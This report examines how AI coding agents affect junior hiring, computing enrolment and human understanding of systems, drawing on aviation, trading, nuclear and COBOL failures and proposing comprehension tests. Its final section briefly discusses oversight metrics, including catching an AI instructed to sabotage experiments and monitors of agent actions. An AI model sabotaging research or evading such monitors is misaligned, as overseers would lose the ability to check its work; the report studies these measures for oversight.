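Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Their most important reservation concerns education. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points after the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points after they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3.

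These may have been bad years for young graduates in general, for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. A summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method.

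### Junior hiring at firms that adopted AI

Occupations differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead. They used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, and these made up under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

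Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. The two began to diverge in early 2023, and after six quarters junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower than the trend at other firms predicted. Senior employment at adopters kept rising as before. A stricter test compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, to exclude anything that affected the whole firm, and also gave an estimate of about 9%.

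Slower hiring again explains most of the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that tasks AI can do became less common in adopting firms' junior job advertisements after 2023, but tasks that used to belong to seniors did not measurably replace them. This is the most direct evidence for the first steps of the theory, because it suggests that juniors lost routine work without gaining harder work to learn from.

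The decline began in early 2023, when AI could not yet replace many junior programmers, which casts a little doubt on AI as the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, they may start hiring again. The data end in 2025, so they don't show any effects of the far more capable agents of 2026.

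### Interest rates, overhiring and studies that found little effect

Central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, soon after many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A firm with too many staff often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which hurts young people most because they don't yet have jobs. An employment gap between young and experienced workers could therefore open even if AI had no effect.

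Interest rates seem unlikely to explain most of it. The gap in the ADP data kept widening into mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates hardly changed it. The gap also persisted when the researchers left out technology firms and computing jobs. The same researchers had made a similar case in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that unexpected rate changes affected juniors at adopters differently.

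The after-effects of the pandemic are harder to rule out. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already followed different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that employment in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its usual position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction.

Other researchers have found no widespread loss of jobs in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree, citing work by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag. This result is compatible with a large fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25, because they make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and such a fall would barely change the total.

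Humlum and Vestergaard also observed a decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but firms that adopted AI mainly reorganised their work and did not cut staff. This suggests that something other than adoption may have caused much of the Danish decline. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in the United States, but the size of the reduction is still very uncertain.

### Enrolment in computing degrees

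Students are also moving away from computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, computing enrolment fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges. Graduate computing enrolment fell by 10.4%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, and health subjects gained students, so people were choosing other subjects rather than not attending college.

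Computing enrolment also fell the year before. In autumn 2025, it dropped 8.1% among undergraduates at four-year colleges and 14.0% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). The graduate declines for the two years compound to about 23%, but *Business Standard* reported 27%, possibly because the sources cover different sets of colleges. The 2026 figures are also preliminary, based on data from only about 46% of institutions, according to Palmer and Knott's *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (2026).

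These declines follow a boom. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that four-year computer science programmes had 148,886 students in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. A further fall of 12.4% would leave about 181,000, still a fifth more than in 2018.

Some students may also have moved to degrees with a different name. At the University of California, computer science enrolment fell by 6% in 2025, the first decline since the early 2000s. Government Technology reports that San Diego was the only campus where enrolment did not fall, and also the only one with a major in AI.

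AI is a plausible reason for undergraduates to avoid computing, given the news about entry-level jobs. The decline in graduate enrolment has other obvious causes. Michigan Public (2026) attributes the drop in international graduate students, mostly on master's courses, to cancelled research funding and federal limits on visas, though it also reports that AI has influenced the move away from computing. New caps on graduate student loans also took effect in 2026.

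Enrolment figures for science, engineering and health as a whole show how much visas matter. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US government statistics agency NCSES, reports that the number of students on temporary visas studying full time for a master's degree fell by 26% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of citizens and permanent residents doing so rose by 8%.

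Enrolment may also recover on its own. If fewer people graduate and companies want programmers again, pay should rise and attract students back. The head of Neumont University, a technology college, told MarketWatch that falling enrolment could eventually create a shortage of graduates and improve their prospects. He has a financial interest in attracting students, but the argument is sound, and computing enrolment did grow again after its slump in the early 2000s. However, students respond to the current job market and graduate four years later, when demand may have changed.

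### Doctorates in machine learning

Many of the people who build frontier models have doctorates, so doctoral figures are more relevant here than figures for bachelor's degrees. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that North American departments reporting in both 2024 and 2025 admitted 12.8% fewer new doctoral students in computing but awarded 14.4% more doctorates. Most 2025 graduates had started in the early 2020s, when departments were admitting more students. The worked example describes the same delay, and the Computing Research Association expects the fall in admissions to lead to fewer doctorates in the early 2030s.

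Fear of AI does not seem to have put off applicants to computing doctorates. The Computing Research Association reports that applications to 63 departments with complete records rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. The number of applicants may have grown less, because some people apply to several departments. Still, new doctoral enrolment in computing more likely fell because departments had fewer places to offer. New full-time doctoral enrolment across science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in the same year, so computing's decline was not unusual.

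Little of the evidence covers machine learning separately. AI and machine learning were the largest specialty among new computing doctorates in 2025, and an earlier edition of the survey put their share at 28%, as Inside Higher Ed reported. But the survey records the specialties of graduates, and its admission figures don't separate out machine learning, so the number of future specialists could be growing even while computing as a whole shrinks.

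A shortage of teachers may come sooner. Among new doctoral graduates with known jobs from the same 63 departments, the share who went into industry rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, while the share who stayed in academia fell from 40% to 33%. Departments lost tenure-track staff at every rank, though they expect to hire more assistant professors next year.

### Faster learning and newcomers from other fields

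AI might help juniors learn faster, so that a field needs fewer of them. In the worked example, if better teaching raised the share of juniors who become experts from 60% to 75%, 800 hires a year would produce the same 600 experts as before. Shortening the training would help less. If hiring stayed at 800 a year and the share at 60%, the field would eventually have 9,600 experts. Cutting the training from eight years to six, so that each expert worked two years longer, would raise this only to 10,560.

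There is little evidence so far that AI helps juniors learn faster. Experiments cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI raises the output of less experienced workers most, but workers can produce more without learning more. Developers who used AI to learn a new library scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Junior promotions rose slightly at firms that adopted AI, which might mean juniors were learning faster or just that the firms had senior posts to fill.

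People from other fields could also enter if they no longer need to write code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent exactly which accounting rules a program must follow and notice when the program breaks one.

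The analysis counts a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The user's profession mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and other users 5% to 7%.

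This is encouraging for anyone who worries about a shortage of programmers, especially since intermediate users did nearly as well as experts. But the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Anthropic also doesn't know whether anyone later used the code, or whether the users could later explain or change it, so Naur's group B could have scored well on a measure like this.

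The result also has a different meaning inside an AI company, where the problem is usually in machine learning itself. Someone directing an agent to improve a training method needs to know which comparisons are fair and which results are too good to be true. If knowledge of the problem matters more than coding, AI companies may be able to hire physicists or statisticians who code badly, but those people would still have to learn machine learning somewhere. Researchers have traditionally learned it by running experiments, and agents now run many of those experiments.

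Existing experts can lose skills too. In *Stack Underflow* (2026), the software engineer Jarett Malouf describes failing a simple coding test after more than a decade of coding, although he could still have taught the solution.

### National figures and the people who build frontier models

None of these studies counts junior research posts at frontier AI companies. Only a few thousand people build frontier models, so national job figures would hardly change if these companies stopped hiring juniors or hired twice as many. ADP's records classify people by occupation, which puts a frontier researcher in the same category as many people doing different work. Researchers could probably use résumé data like Hosseini and Lichtinger's to follow junior staff at named companies, but that study's published results combine thousands of firms.

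Headcounts also don't measure what people learn. A company could keep hiring as many juniors as before and have them spend the day passing work to agents. They would look the same in payroll data as juniors who were learning to design experiments. The decline in questions between teams at OpenAI is better evidence about staff training inside a frontier company than any national figure, though it is only one company's account.

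Frontier companies are also less likely than other employers to run short of experts, because they can recruit worldwide and pay more than almost anyone else. Universities, government agencies and independent evaluators compete for many of the same people on much smaller budgets, so a general shortage would probably affect them first. Outsiders depend on these institutions to check what the companies report.

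## Earlier systems that their operators no longer understood

Organisations lost their understanding of important systems long before AI could write code. Four cases from aviation, finance, nuclear weapons and government show different ways this can happen.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, traces the crash to a brief loss of speed readings. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which neither had practised in flight.

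The aircraft was still flyable. In the investigators' simulation, if nobody had touched the controls, it would have rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed height. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. In less than a minute the aircraft had slowed so much that it was stalling, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the pilots' speed displays had been wrong for about a minute at most.

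The cockpit's messages and warnings made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the on-screen messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid below that speed. At least twice, the pilot pulled the nose up and the warning stopped, so the wrong action seemed to work. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. Its computers prevent stalls in normal operation, but they had withdrawn that protection along with the autopilot.

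Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but the BEA took the steep climb as a sign that the crew had not absorbed this material.

The aviation industry had some warning. The investigators examined 13 earlier flights on which similar aircraft lost their speed readings. They found no sign that any crew had followed the official procedure, which tells pilots to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Air France, Airbus and the regulators focused on improving the probes and assumed that the procedure was enough to manage the remaining risk. Air France modified the first of its aircraft two days before the crash.

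Routine inspections were unlikely to reveal the weakness. The French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year at an airline that made 350,000 flights, and crews under inspection generally knew how to behave.

Investigators took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from Air France Flight 447 and more than three years to publish their final report. Airbus flew test flights to help them interpret the vibrations before the stall. One of the 41 recommendations from the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, was that pilots regularly practice flying by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned about operators' lack of practice at manual control in 1983.

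### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software placed millions of unintended orders, and the company lost more than $460 million on about 45 minutes of trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

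The faulty program was part of a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A function called Power Peg counted the shares bought so far and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. For an order of 500 shares, it might send five orders of 100 and then stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

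This did no harm for seven years because nothing called the old function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

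Staff had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, senior staff could see a huge position building up in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from.

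The operators understood the fault so poorly that their attempted repair made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which left the old Power Peg code to handle the flag there too.

The fault was simple once somebody had found it. But the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses had pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The company merged with another trading firm the year after the error. The SEC required it to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software.

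Knight could have avoided most of the loss without anyone remembering Power Peg. The SEC says a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it. Automatically comparing the orders entering and leaving the router could have stopped the trading early. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The case is good evidence both that forgotten code can be dangerous and that a company can limit the damage from code it doesn't understand.

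### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it until 1989 for the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles, and then closed the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant survived.

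Unlike Knight, the NNSA recognised the risk at the start. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and develop a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead project, the NNSA had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

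In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank and said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting to produce a complex material. It accepted that the departure of experienced staff had made this harder.

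An article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, suggests how both accounts could be partly right. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, so some kind of recipe existed. But the new factory made the material purer than before, and the warheads needed one of the old impurities. The original makers had depended on this impurity without documenting or controlling it. Once the new team discovered its role, they could add the right amount and monitor it.

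The new team therefore understood Fogbank better in one respect than the people who first made it. The old process had worked even though nobody knew that one of its ingredients mattered, so part of the knowledge that seemed lost had never existed. More complete records would have helped with the rest, but they could not have listed that ingredient.

The $69 million includes more than the cost of lost knowledge. The GAO blames much of it on poor management, and points out that the factory's opening was delayed by almost exactly as long as the warheads were. With an extra year, the same people might have solved the problem on schedule.

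### Government COBOL systems

Many American government agencies still calculate benefits, pensions and taxes with programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Some of these programs have run for more than 40 years, and many of the people who wrote them have retired. Federal auditors reported in 2016 that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired staff to maintain its COBOL programs.

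The language is fairly easy to learn, but finding out why a program contains a particular rule is harder. A benefits program might, for example, treat seasonal workers differently if they first claimed before 1984. A new programmer can see what the rule does, but may not know whether the law still requires it or which other programs depend on the result. Agencies can overlook this loss of knowledge for years because the payments keep going out correctly.

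An agency's poor understanding of its own system becomes obvious when it suddenly has to change that system. In April 2020, as the pandemic brought record numbers of unemployment claims, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Congress also added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because officials doubted that the states' old systems could quickly calculate a different supplement for each worker. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

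Lost understanding was probably only part of the problem, since the states also had old equipment, small budgets and far more claims than usual. The historian Mar Hicks has argued that New Jersey's COBOL programs kept working in 2020 and that the failures came from a newer website written in Java. Nobody can reliably estimate how much the agencies' lost knowledge cost, though the GAO could at least attempt such an estimate for Fogbank.

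Agencies have recovered the knowledge slowly, by bringing back retirees, training new staff and comparing the code with old laws and manuals. Some have replaced the programs. Replacement is risky because the old code may be the only complete record of the rules, and a new program that omits a rule may underpay people without anyone noticing.

### AI that explains old code

AI systems can now do part of this work. They can explain in plain English what a COBOL program does, draft a version of it in a modern language, and trace which programs use a given piece of data. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley said that an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models had reviewed nine million lines of old code and saved the bank's developers 280,000 hours. The tool turns the code into plain-English specifications, which developers use to rewrite it.

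At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 45,000 hours to read nine million lines. The bank's own estimate of the time saved is about six times that, so it presumably also includes the time people would have spent writing the specifications. The estimate doesn't measure how many specifications were wrong or how well the developers understood the programs afterwards. The students with Copilot also got more done without understanding their application any better.

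Even so, agencies are better placed than they were ten years ago. Reading millions of lines of code used to cost so much that organisations rarely tried it before something broke. An AI agent can now do it in advance, and people can check its description of the old program by running that program on test cases and comparing the results with what the description predicts. If, according to the description, anyone with less than 20 weeks of work gets nothing, a tester can enter one worker with 19 weeks and another with 20.

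The other cases suggest that such tools would work better when the information they need has been recorded. An agent asked to examine Knight's router in 2012 could probably have discovered from the code that Power Peg was still there, without a working counter, and that the new code reused its flag. The Fogbank records would have helped an agent less, because they didn't explain the importance of the impurity. It could have suggested experiments, but somebody would still have had to make the material and test it.

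Old government code falls between these two cases. The rules are in the program, but the reasons for them may be in a lawyer's memo from 1983 or nowhere. An agent may also present a plausible guess as the reason, which would be worse than admitting that nobody knows.

### How AI development compares

Knight's mistake could easily recur in the code that trains AI models. Suppose an agent moves a function that an old data filter depends on. The tests still pass because no current training run uses the filter. A year later, another agent switches the filter on, and it removes most of the examples in one language. As with Power Peg, the fault would have existed long before it had any visible effect.

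Normal operation can also give AI developers false confidence. If the last ten training runs went well, the team has good evidence that the process works under the conditions of those runs, but little evidence about whether anyone could diagnose a failure in the eleventh. The 13 flights that survived a loss of airspeed readings gave the aviation industry similarly weak evidence about its pilots' abilities.

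The Fogbank case is probably the closest to AI research, where a method can also work for reasons its developers don't know. A training recipe might depend on an accidental detail of how someone cleaned the data years ago, and an agent that cleans it more thoroughly could make the next model worse. A hidden condition like this may also explain why the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found had trouble at production scale.

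Recovering lost understanding of AI systems could take longer than in these cases, because AI systems change faster. Power Peg stayed the same from 2005 to 2012, so investigators could study the code that had failed. At a company where agents write most of the code, a person who spends three months relearning a component may find that agents have replaced it.

Fast change can also help people notice that they don't understand a system, because they often discover this when they try to alter it, as Storey's students did. Government agencies could go for years without discovering it. But if AI agents make all the changes successfully, people have no occasion to discover it, however often the code changes.

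AI development also differs in where the evidence comes from after a failure. The BEA could work out what the crew saw almost second by second, using recorders that took no part in flying the aircraft. In an AI company, the same model may write the training code and explain what went wrong, so investigators would need records as independent as those from the flight recorders.

The final difference favours AI developers, who have capable assistants from the beginning, whereas the Fogbank team had to reconstruct a process 20 years later from poor records. An AI agent could record every experiment as it happens, including the failures, and search all the records when something breaks. It could also have read Knight's 97 emails before the market opened. Such help is most useful when people have time to check it, and the Fogbank team had years, while the crew of flight 447 had less than a minute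 before the stall.

### Poorly understood systems that never failed

These cases can't show how often lost understanding leads to disaster, because investigators write long reports about crashes and huge losses, not about forgotten code that someone deletes without incident. Many poorly understood systems, including COBOL programs that pay benefits to millions of people, have run for decades without a catastrophe.

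The official reports contain some of this missing evidence. Power Peg sat unused for nine years before it did any harm. On the 13 earlier flights, crews made roughly the same mistake when they lost airspeed readings, which was not applying the procedure, but all of them kept control. The BEA left out at least one similar flight because it had no report from the crew, and airlines may never have reported others, so the risk of a crash can't be put at one in 14.

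Companies can also suffer large losses without forgetting anything. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. According to the SEC, Knight responded with changes meant to prevent that exact mistake, and did not consider more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. Better controls might have prevented this loss and the much larger one ten months later.

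To estimate the risk fairly, researchers would need to choose a sample of systems before anyone knew which would fail, and measure how well the operators understood each one. They could then see whether the poorly understood systems failed more often, after allowing for age, complexity and the quality of safeguards.

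## Measuring human understanding of an AI-built system

A company could measure today how well its people understand its systems, before one fails. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that understanding depends on the task, so the tests have to suit what each person needs it for. An engineer on call for a data pipeline has to be able to trace a fault through it. A manager who approves training runs doesn't need to do this, but should know which results would justify stopping one.

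### The truck factor

The best-known measure of how knowledge is spread across a team is the truck factor, the number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or resign, before the project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's version history, the record of who changed which file. They give each developer an authorship score for each file:

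3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes they have made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people have made. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

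Avelino and colleagues found that 65% of 133 popular GitHub projects had a truck factor of one or two. They then surveyed developers from 67 of the projects. In 84% of valid answers, developers at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the truck factor. The truck factor also depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a truck factor of 250 when its thousands of installation recipes were included and 2 when they were not.

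Coding agents make the authorship score much less informative. A developer who adds a new file in a single change scores 4.555, whether they spent a week writing it or merged an agent's work without reading it. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that the truck factor therefore no longer measures knowledge, and that no reweighting can fix it because the version history doesn't record whether anyone understood the code.

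Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated what happens to a project's truck factor when developers lose credit for copied code. From files that linked to ChatGPT conversations, they estimated an average copying rate of 39%. They then removed 39% of developers' credit for lines added to some of the files in 24 well-known projects. The truck factor fell in 86 of 120 calculations, by a median of two people, and rose in one. They assumed that people learn less from copied lines, so the results show how sensitive the truck factor is to that assumption but don't measure how much anyone understood.

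Wheeler probably goes a little too far, because a person's name on a file is still some evidence that they understand it. In the Rostock experiment, people found errors much faster in code they had produced with an AI chat than in code they had never seen. But the name is very weak evidence if the person merged an agent's files without opening them. The truck factor also treats all files alike, a weakness that predates AI. A project can have a high truck factor even if nobody knows how its safety filters work.

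### Prediction tests and simulatability

Storey considers it a reliable sign of cognitive debt when someone makes a change and gets a completely different result from the one they expected. A prediction test measures how often people's expectations are correct. Before a change runs, people write down what they think it will do, and the company counts how often they are right. The score has to be compared with a baseline, because if nine changes in ten have no effect on a system's speed, someone who always predicts "no effect" will score 90%.

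Interpretability researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they have developed careful tests of this. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output after part of the input is changed.

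Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two models, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied examples of a model's decisions and predicted what the model would decide in other cases, then saw explanations of the same examples and predicted again. The explanations didn't cover the test cases, so they couldn't reveal the answers. Hase and Bansal also balanced the model's correct and incorrect decisions, because otherwise students could have scored well by judging the film reviews themselves.

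Most of the explanations did not clearly help. One method, LIME, which lists the details that most influenced a decision, raised accuracy on the income model by about 11 percentage points. Another, which shows a similar known case, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by almost 10 points. These were the only two statistically significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

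*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) also lets people answer that they can't infer the output. It judges an explanation by its generality (whether it tells people about the model's behaviour on other inputs) and its precision (whether what they infer is correct). A company could score its staff in a similar way. An engineer who answers six questions out of twenty and gets them all right may be safer to rely on than one who answers all twenty and gets eight wrong.

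The same method could work for a training pipeline. A tester shows a researcher the settings and results of a small training run, then proposes one change, such as switching off the filter that removes duplicate documents. The researcher predicts whether the model's final error will rise, fall or stay within the normal variation between runs, and the team runs the changed version to check. Small runs cost less, but a researcher who can predict their results may still be wrong about a large run.

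Some of the questions should cover cases where the pipeline does something its designers didn't intend, since anyone who has read the design document could answer the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives an invented example in which a team's program ranks training runs and passes the best model on to other teams. The team lead says the program excludes runs that stop early, but the code fills in those runs' missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. People had reviewed every change to the program, and it had passed all its automatic checks.

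Evaluators should score questions about the pipeline separately from questions about the trained model, because even the best experts often can't predict what a model will do. Prediction is also only part of understanding. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who had used an agent predicted the effects of changes as well as those who hadn't, but were worse at explaining what their code was for.

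A company could also use these tests to check whether agents' reports are useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people's predictions before and after they read a model's explanation of itself, and engineers could likewise make predictions before and after reading an agent's account of a code change. Having another AI system make the predictions would be cheaper, but its scores would not show what the staff understand, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict without using the explanation.

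### Drills, incidents and explanations

A company can also hide faults in a copy of its system and count how many its staff find within a fixed time, as Oertel and colleagues did with small programs. Good programmers will find some faults even in code they don't know, so equally skilled people from another team should take the same test. If the system's own team finds 14 of 20 faults and the outsiders find 11, knowledge of the system may account for only three of the 14.

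Another measure is how long people take to diagnose an incident without AI. Wheeler predicts that teams with a high truck factor but little understanding will take longer to resolve unfamiliar incidents, pass more of them to other people, and more often get the first repair wrong. Nobody has tested this prediction, because there is not yet a way to measure a whole team's understanding.

Diagnosis times from real incidents can mislead. If agents deal with the easy incidents, people get only the hard ones, and their average time rises even if they understand the system as well as before. Banning AI during a real failure to test people without its help would prolong the failure. Replaying old incidents for people who weren't involved avoids both problems.

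To find out whether knowledge has spread beyond one person, a company can choose components at random, ask someone other than the author to explain each one, and measure the share explained correctly. Confident speakers may get too much credit, especially if the examiner doesn't know the component either. If an agent wrote the code, there may be no expert to judge the explanation, so the examiner should test it against the running program.

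Finally, a company can take a random sample of recent changes and ask the person responsible for each one why they made it, what alternatives they considered, and what evidence they had. If people can justify 40 out of 50 changes, they could probably justify between 67% and 89% of all recent changes. Trivial changes can raise this figure, so important ones need a separate sample. People can also invent a good reason afterwards. Notes written at the time of the change help to detect this, unless an agent wrote them.

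### A team of ten and twenty components

Suppose a team of ten maintains twenty components that matter for safety, such as the filter that removes dangerous material from training data and the monitor that tracks agents' actions. Each person takes a short pass-fail test on each component, which gives 200 results.

In team A, all ten people pass on 12 of the components, five people pass on each of another four, and nobody passes on the last four. That makes 120 + 20 = 140 passes, or 70%. If each person has two of those 20 passes, everyone scores exactly 70%, so nobody looks weak. Team B consists of specialists, and exactly three people pass on each component, for a total of only 60 passes.

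| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 30% |
| Components that someone understands | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fewest people who understand any one component | 0 | 3 |

Team B is in a much better position despite its lower average. If the agent monitor is one of the four components that nobody on team A understands, nobody on that team can repair it safely, however well all ten people know the data filter. A team can also raise its average without closing any gaps, because the average rises by the same half a percentage point whether a sixth person learns a component that five already understand or someone learns one that nobody understood.

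Coverage, the share of components that at least one person understands, is therefore more informative than the average. The last row of the table is a kind of truck factor based on test results instead of authorship. Team B could lose any two people, and each component would still have someone who understands it.

But coverage is very sensitive to lucky passes. If none of ten people understands a component, but each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. On average, one or two of team A's four gaps would then go unnoticed. The company should therefore retest anyone who is the only person to pass on a component. It should also ask how components affect each other. Knight Capital's failure came from a new use of an old flag, which separate questions about each part of the program might not have revealed.

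### Proposals for measuring oversight at AI companies

Outsiders who want to follow the automation of AI research depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics to fill such gaps. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They count understanding the research process as part of oversight, but none of their metrics tests it directly. Several measure related things:

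- how often a company's oversight systems catch an AI that researchers have told to sabotage experiments
- what share of AI-produced work has defects, and how long people take to discover them, for each level of review
- how much time researchers spend checking AI output
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval

The record of defects is probably the most useful of these measures, because it could show whether human review makes a difference. However, Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate, and a company that is bad at finding defects will appear to have few. Time spent checking is easier to record but doesn't show how hard anyone was thinking.

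Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, changes with detectable AI use received 36% as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as all changes had in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many. Reviewers may have had fewer faults to point out, and Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures as a reason to investigate, not as a measure of understanding.

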